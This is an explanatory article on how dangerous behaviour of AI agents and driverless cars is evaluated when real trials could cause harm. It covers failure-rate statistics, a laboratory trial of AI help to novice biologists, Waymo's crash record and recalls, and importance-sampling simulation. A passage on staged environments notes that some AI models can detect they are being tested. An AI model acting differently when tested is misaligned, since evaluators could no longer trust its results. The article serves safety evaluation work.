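# Evaluating dangerous behaviour of agents when real-world trials could cause harm

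## Why some dangerous behaviour cannot simply be tried out

Safety evaluation of autonomous systems means estimating how often and how badly a machine that acts on its own will do harm. Engineers have long done this for equipment with a single job, such as an autopilot. General agents are a newer subject. These are AI systems that use tools or a body to pursue goals over many steps, across more than one kind of task. Examples include a program that answers its user's mail, writes code and makes payments, and a household robot that takes spoken instructions. Evaluators want to know whether such a system will, under some circumstances, injure a bystander, break into a computer network or help somebody make a weapon.

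The most informative way to test for dangerous behaviour is to run the finished system where it will be used, among the people who happen to be there, but that trial can cause the harm it is meant to predict. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through hardware, points out that some of this harm is irreversible. An emergency stop does not always prevent harm, because a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can hurt someone by freezing.

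Delay can also lead to deaths, which is a central issue in the debate over driverless cars. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, published on Schneier on Security in December 2025, reproduces two passages that draw opposite lessons from medicine. In one, a neurosurgeon compares the cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early, and notes that more than 39,000 Americans died in crashes in a year. In the other, someone who co-wrote a book on autonomous driving argues that a drug trial with as many deaths would surely have been halted, and that no drug company may excuse a death by saying that cancer patients die anyway. This overstates how strict medicine is, since trial monitors tolerate deaths as long as the treated patients fare no worse than the others. A stronger objection is that pedestrians in front of a test car, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to the risk.

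### Four substitutes for the real trial

Testers get round the dilemma, as far as they can, with four substitutes, which they usually combine.

In a simulation, a computer calculates the world around the system being tested, so the system's actions have no outside effect. A simulated car can crash ten thousand times in a night without hurting anyone. But a simulation misses whatever its programmers did not model or modelled wrongly. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulation idealised how the gripper yields and assumed perfectly steady timing. Engineers call this difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. Unlike recorded data, a simulator still allows closed-loop testing, in which the system's actions change what it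 meets next. If a driving program tested on recorded footage chooses to brake, the footage continues unchanged.

A staged environment is a real but controlled setting set up for the test, such as a test track, a cadaver or an isolated computer network. Its physics or software is real, but it lacks the variety of the outside world. It may also lack the consequence that matters. Singh and colleagues note that results from a closed network for practising cyberattacks cannot support a claim about physical safety unless the attack connects to some physical effect. Some AI models can also detect that a staged setting is a test.

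A proxy is something harmless that testers measure in place of the harm itself. For example, they may count near misses instead of crashes, or ask an agent exam questions on virology instead of having it try to make a virus. Measuring a proxy doesn't show how it relates to the harm, so someone has to establish that separately.

Gradual exposure is real use that starts where little can go wrong and widens as evidence accumulates. Its great advantage is that the real outcome can occur. However, its early stages are too small to include many of the rare events that a wide release will bring, and the people nearby bear the remaining risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that makes the widening less arbitrary. It ties each stage of a deployment to a statistical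 lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead, so the fleet stays small while there is little evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

All four substitutes produce records of trials, and developers like to report that nothing went wrong in them. The strength of such a record depends on its length, and the calculation is short. Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a clean record would take extraordinary luck. Statisticians by convention draw the line at luck that occurs one time in twenty, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the solution of

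(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

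Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They credit it to Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 cases. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a true death rate of almost 3%. Claiming a rate below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without an event, and claiming a rate below one in a million requires about three million.

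### The mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They treated each mile as a trial. With R for the probability of getting through a mile without a failure and C for the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only death rates above about 230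 per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the rate for human drivers.

The 275 million miles often quoted as the distance needed to show parity with human drivers is a best case, because it assumes that the cars kill no one. A car with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. Once deaths occur, the tester has to estimate a rate from a count, and the relative uncertainty of that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the count. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, knowing the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.20)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes more than 11 billion miles. The dilemma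 is that a method that works by counting deaths cannot finish until close to a hundred people have died, and it takes longer the safer the cars are.

Frequent events can be studied with far less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, which reduces the failure-free distance to 3.9 million miles. Reported crashes occur 190 times per 100 million miles, which reduces it to 1.6 million, about a month's driving for the hundred cars. A tester who cannot wait for deaths can therefore use crashes or hard braking as a proxy and hope that these rise and fall with deaths.

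Testing with a hundred thousand cars instead of a hundred would be faster, but it would already be the mass operation that the test is meant to help decide whether to allow. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an exchange about this from a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. The software engineer Derek Jones argued that a hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and he called the 400-year figure silly. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's in London, replied that the RAND question was whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered roughly 275 million miles, most of them after the decision that such a test was supposed to inform.

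The same problem came up earlier in aviation. Strigini and Bev Littlewood argued in 1993 that if the target is one accident in a billion flying hours, the flying a manufacturer can do before certification adds almost nothing to its prior confidence. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without an accident, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Ladkin (2025), in the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, regretted that the RAND study overlooked this older work but did not find the study's questions or answers dated.

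### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if the software stays fixed, the trials are independent and the conditions do not change. A driverless car does not quite meet any of these requirements, and a general agent is even further from meeting them.

Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, which may come weekly, may invalidate the evidence from miles driven before it. Chambers holds that changing any line of code or network parameter invalidates that evidence. That seems too strict as a working rule. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry evidence across a change, provided the assessor can argue, on grounds other than the mileage, that the new version is an improvement.

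The assumption that trials are independent fails in a less obvious way. A car's safety monitor may judge the planned movement many times on one approach to a junction, and Salako and Muhammad concede that such closely coupled decisions are at best approximately independent. Similarly, ten thousand repetitions of one simulated junction are much closer to one trial than to ten thousand. The count of failures can also be doubtful. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to determine whether it was necessary.

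Engineers write down the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a system is meant to work and call this its operational design domain. Miles on dry suburban streets are weak evidence of safety on icy motorways, and Koopman notes that companies have an incentive to compare their cars' easy miles with a human average that includes hard ones. The human average also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and about 1.2 in 2024, and the 2024 figure would reduce the 275 million miles to 250 million. For a general agent, it may be impossible to write down such a domain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats driving as only a partial model for general robots because they take open-ended instructions and handle objects whose properties are uncertain.

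Strigini accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong but still defends the calculation, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts in its favour is badly overoptimistic. Adding other evidence is more realistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with Bayesian inference, in which a record of safe driving raises or lowers the confidence that the assessor already had from design and verification. The answer then depends heavily on that earlier confidence, so it needs its own justification. Assessors usually justify it in a safety case, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting.

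### A proxy and the real outcome: AI help in the biology laboratory

Much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from proxies, which are useful only to the extent that they predict the real outcome. Researchers have rarely been able to test how well they do. The best-documented attempt concerns the fear that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help untrained people make a dangerous virus.

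The results of the written tests were alarming. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then gave such models to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Across eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that the experts took.

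Nobody can ethically test whether AI helps novices make a pathogen by having them try to make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that approximated this test with a staged environment and a harmless stand-in. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to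 cause disease. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these rates in advance. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists among them were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

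The two studies drew on many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so most of the contrast probably comes from the tasks and how people worked on them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to follow on video than in text. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, heavier use of the models did not predict success.

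The trial could not rule out that the models helped. It recorded only nine successes, which, as in the mileage calculation, is too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates, and at the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were signs of modest help, since more people succeeded at cell culture with AI (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that in mid-2025 the written tests greatly overstated what a novice could do at the bench with AI, but a smaller benefit may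 well have been real.

How far this holds for later models is unknown, because the laboratory trial is slow. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Written tests therefore remain in routine use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, includes the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 94% figure. Its version is text-only and leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they need images.

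METR, a co-author of the trial, proposes giving every model written tests and running a laboratory trial perhaps twice a year to check what the scores mean. In the months between trials, a model may be more dangerous than its scores suggest. METR accepts this risk only where misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download and keep.

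## Waymo: from simulation to streets without a safety driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has tested one driving system with all four substitutes and put it into daily service. It runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles. Waymo publishes that mileage, which few of its competitors do, so outsiders can work out how often the cars crash. They can also see which faults were discovered only in service.

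### The stages before driverless service

Testing of this kind starts with replay. Engineers record sensor data from cars with a person at the wheel, then run new software on the recordings to check whether it would have detected a cyclist or planned to brake. For closed-loop tests, they simulate road users who respond to the software's actions, and they vary the speeds and timings. They then test a real car against staged hazards on a closed course.

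Safety tests need a standard for passing. Waymo says on its public safety data hub that it compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard, a stricter standard than the average motorist. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because software that keeps to the speed limit and never drinks will not start the crashes that speeding and drink cause. The reconstructions also contained only mistakes that people make, so they could not reveal any that are unique to the software.

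Waymo's software first drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. Waymo employees then ride with the driver's seat empty, followed later by members of the public. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, dates the public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles.

Waymo explains only in general terms what permits each step. Every candidate software release must meet acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation around it. The company then makes a safety case for the release and uses the later crash record to check the whole procedure. On the hub, Waymo gives no values for the criteria and does not say which result allowed which stage to begin, so outsiders have to take the early decisions largely on trust.

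Driverless mileage cannot have influenced those decisions much. The cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020. Even with no injuries, the rule of three would have excluded only rates above about 40 injury crashes per million miles, roughly twenty times the human rate there. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, acknowledge in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that estimates at first deployment rest on testing alone.

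The early miles were also easier. Scanlon and colleagues cite an analysis of San Francisco in which the first test areas had a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the taxis went where the customers were, and human drivers' crash rate on those streets was more than 30% above the county's. By 2024, the fleet was driving 20.9 million driverless miles a year in Phoenix and 13.5 million in San Francisco.

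Waymo added freeways last. Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

To compare its fleet fairly with human drivers, Waymo uses the same unit for both: the number of vehicles that crashed per mile driven. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but both cars' mileage counts towards the total miles driven. The crash rate is therefore lower than the crashed-vehicle rate. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

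To compare its taxis with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo takes human crashes from police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives most weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, whereas the federal government estimates that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to correct for under-reporting.

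The results through June 2026 are as follows. The counts follow from the percentages and differences on the hub.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles | Human-driven vehicles over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Based on Waymo's 183 injury crashes, the reduction in such crashes is between 79% and 85%, allowing for chance variation in that count but treating the human rate as exact. The reduction for serious injuries is based on only three crashes and ranges from 85% to 99%. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, where they had 88 compared with an expected 169. These collisions make up nearly half of the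 fleet's injury crashes.

The estimate of the human crash rate adds more uncertainty than chance does. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% would fall to about 74%. The choice of area can matter more. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not correct for under-reporting, got 1.27. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than the first figure but only about half lower than the second. Waymo's benchmark is probably better for the dense streets its taxis use, but the percentage for a single city deserves caution.

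Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting differently. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police had the car been an ordinary one. Only 22% qualified, even when they included doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). They judged the Waymo car to be the likely main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and a possible one in another five. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

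Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, is just as large. The human average Waymo is compared with includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a fleet safe.

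### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. In a study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's fleet had none, but this is weak evidence that it is safer, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

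Waymo cars have since been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. Shaban, of the local NBC station, reported that a passenger in another car died and that nobody was blaming the Waymo. It was the first fatal collision in the country to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat. Boing Boing (2025) reported another fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, that September. A third followed in Dallas in August 2026, which was also not Waymo's fault, according to Alvarez (2026).

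At the human rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's fleet was involved in two, if the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are the only ones up to June 2026. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, so the result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, provided that the two are correlated for software as they are for people.

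The total also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes for each version, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service has performed so far, but it gives much less assurance about the next release, as Waymo learned in the autumn of 2025.

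### School buses

American law requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software already had a rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted the movements of other road users, and with the new predictions it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and drove past to clear the path. The rule had not caused this before the release.

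Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, and the regulator opened an inquiry on 17 October after media reports. Waymo validated a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The formal recall followed in December. It declared a safety defect, but no car had to visit a garage because the correction was a software update. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

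The problem continued after the correction. The Robot Report described a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. In one, a student was still in the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further cases in Austin, including two from January 2026. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

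A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, which is investigating, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact, and the child reported minor injuries.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain to exclude places and weather with a high risk of such floods while it worked on the software.

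Freeway construction proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering closed construction zones that spring. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp-closure signs on 11 April and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo then restricted freeway driving and added precautions, but on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or prioritised avoiding some other hazard. Because the seven cars made the same mistake on the same day, their drives cannot be treated as independent trials.

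Waymo stopped freeway driving in May, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed down when it detected that it might be in one, but incidents continued. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more between 1 October and 6 November, another update on 6 November, and three more entries into construction zones a few days later.

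California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited three occasions when the cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the Interstate 280 incident as an attempt to pass a police traffic break. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and will keep the ban until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

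Waymo extended the pause to all its freeway service, which covered five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City-street rides continued. Freeway testing with trained specialists also continued (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*). This in effect returned the freeway programme to an earlier stage.

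On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for a fault involving closed lanes and one because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The same article says an update for the hand-signal fault had reportedly already gone out.

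The 82% figure covers only crashes on surface streets, so none of these freeway incidents affects it. It also excludes any event without a crash, such as a car speeding past road workers without hitting anyone or blocking an ambulance, as one did for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Regulators and the company acted on these events because they treated them as near misses. The repeated failure of the remedies is more troubling as evidence about testing. Waymo had validated the school-bus correction before installing it and had months to work on the freeway closures, but in both cases real traffic soon produced situations that the correction did not cover.

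### Uber and Cruise

Developers rely on the safety driver to protect the public during early road tests. That safeguard failed in Tempe in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was in control. Pedestrians often cross outside crosswalks, and a test with a dummy on a closed track could have revealed this flaw without endangering anyone.

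Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already running driverless cars in San Francisco when they began to show unexpected faults. In March 2023, one ran into the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser at the federal regulator, explains that the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the correct reading from the car's laser sensor.

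That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its routine for such cases and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the cautious response, but here it probably made her injuries worse. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company ended driverless operation the same month.

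Outsiders could not tell beforehand whether Cruise was doing worse than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that may have merited a police report, compared with 16 for Waymo, but Cruise had not published the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. Gradual exposure protects the public only if someone other than the operator can see the results in time to stop the next stage.

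### Bystanders who never agreed to take part

The objection that bystanders have not agreed to the risk is hardest to answer when the bystanders are children. A child getting off a school bus cannot opt out of the trial, and may gain nothing from the service whose faults she helps to reveal. A state permit takes the place of her consent, but the agency that grants it is far removed from the streets where the cars drive.

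The dispute in Austin shows that people near the vehicles may have little say over when they operate. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off, and Topka, head of the federal regulator's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Waymo said its recent software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

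Defenders of deployment usually reply that waiting also kills people who never agreed to it. People don't consent to sharing the road with drunk or newly licensed drivers either. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the Governors Highway Safety Association, the association's head complained that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

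This reply is strong only where there is already good evidence that the cars are safer. Waymo now has that evidence for city streets, at least for injuries. Uber had nothing comparable in 2018, and Waymo has published no such comparison for freeways. Even a safer fleet need not run everywhere at all hours. On Waymo's own figures for Austin, handing 100,000 miles of school-hour driving back to average human drivers would lead to about 0.3 additional injury crashes. The district had asked for no more than a pause of that size while Waymo established whether its correction worked, and such a pause would have added little risk.

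## Finding rare crashes in simulated traffic

Real traffic exposed faults in Waymo's software that testing had missed, partly because the situations that trigger them are uncommon. A simulator can run millions of trips, but if its drivers behave as safely as real ones, nearly all of those trips will be uneventful, and measuring the crash rate will take about as many miles as it does on the road. Researchers at the University of Michigan avoid this by making simulated drivers dangerous at chosen moments, then correcting the crash rate for the extra danger with a standard statistical technique called importance sampling.

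### Importance sampling with numbers

Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million. As in the mileage calculation, the precision of the estimated crash rate depends on the number of crashes counted. A typical error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million trips in a plain simulation.

Suppose the other simulated drivers cut in and brake so often that the car crashes once in 100 trips. If each crash is 10,000 times as likely in the simulator as on the road, it counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. Ten thousand trips produce about 100 crashes, which add up to 0.01 of a crash. Dividing that by 10,000 trips again gives a crash rate of one in a million. The error is still about 10%, because it depends on the number of crashes, but the test needs 10,000 trips instead of 100 million.

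In practice the weights differ from crash to crash. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Over n trips, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all trips that crashed

This estimate is unbiased, or right on average, only if q(x) is above zero for every sequence that can end in a crash. Suppose four in ten of the car's crashes happen because another driver runs a red light, but no one runs a red light in the altered traffic. The estimate then settles at 0.6 crashes per million trips instead of the true rate of 1, and running more trips narrows the error bars without correcting the bias.

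Leaving red-light running as rare in the simulator as it is in reality is almost as bad. Red-light crashes then have a weight of 1, and a test of 10,000 trips has only a 0.4% chance of including one. Nearly every test would give an estimate of about 0.6 crashes per million trips. The rare test that included a red-light crash would give about 100 per million, because one crash with a weight of 1 in 10,000 trips adds 100 per million to the estimate.

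### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Choosing which driver should do what, and when, is the hard part. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make these choices. They first built a model of ordinary traffic from recordings of everyday driving. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each simulated car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side.

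In the test, most cars follow this model most of the time. At each step, the simulator uses a formula to check whether any nearby car could cause a crash within about a second. If one could, the network sets the probability that this car makes its dangerous move, and the simulator uses that probability to choose at random whether it does. The simulator then multiplies the trip's weight by the ordinary probability of what the car did, divided by the probability used. For example, if drivers ordinarily cut into such a gap once in 10,000 times and the network raises the probability to one half, a cut-in divides the weight by 5,000, while staying in the lane roughly doubles it.

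The network learned by trial and error, with a reward that rose as the crash estimate became less variable. Only crashes provide information about that variability, and they are separated by long stretches of uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded every time step in which no driver's choice could affect the risk of a crash. In a preliminary experiment, where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned from the remaining data, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

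When the network generated its own training data, it developed blind spots, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues explain that once such a network stops producing a type of crash, it never rediscovers it, and that training may even steer it away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed rule, which chose the dangerous move 1% of the time and otherwise followed ordinary traffic behaviour. They could spot the error because they had also run 234 million plain simulations of the same short trip. That check isn't possible for a system that is too safe or too slow to test with plain simulations.

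On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of trips in the altered traffic, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic, so crashes in the altered traffic had an average weight of about 1/20,000. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took 91,000 trips in the altered traffic, instead of 190 million in ordinary traffic. About 9,400 would have been enough if the weights had been equal, but they varied widely. The same trained traffic also worked on a second driving program without retraining, and was about a thousand times faster than plain simulation.

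### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two empty tracks in Michigan: a 4-kilometre highway loop and Mcity, a mock town. The car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It sent its position by radio to a simulator holding a copy of the track, and the simulator sent back the positions of virtual cars, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The team could also add the virtual cars to the Lincoln's camera images. Because the Lincoln braked and steered in response to virtual cars, it could crash into them repeatedly without damage. This closed-loop test combines a staged environment with simulation.

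| Test | Runs needed in ordinary simulated traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on the highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

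The speed-ups count only the test runs, not the training, which used a cluster of 500 processor cores. The two track figures are also less impressive than they look, because the team used a simpler traffic model on the track. The realistic model would still have required about 10,000 laps. The resulting crash rates are a poor guide to how the Lincoln would fare among human drivers.

Even in the simulated tests, "unbiased" means only that the estimate matches what plain simulation would give, so it can be no more accurate than the traffic model. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles and the road layout but not the weather or temporary changes to the road. In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads, closed lanes and police hand signals. If a simulator gives such situations a probability of zero, no weighting can account for them. Checks on a simulator's credibility, which the UN's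 2026 rules for approving driverless cars address, therefore matter more than the speed-up.

### A driving test for outside examiners

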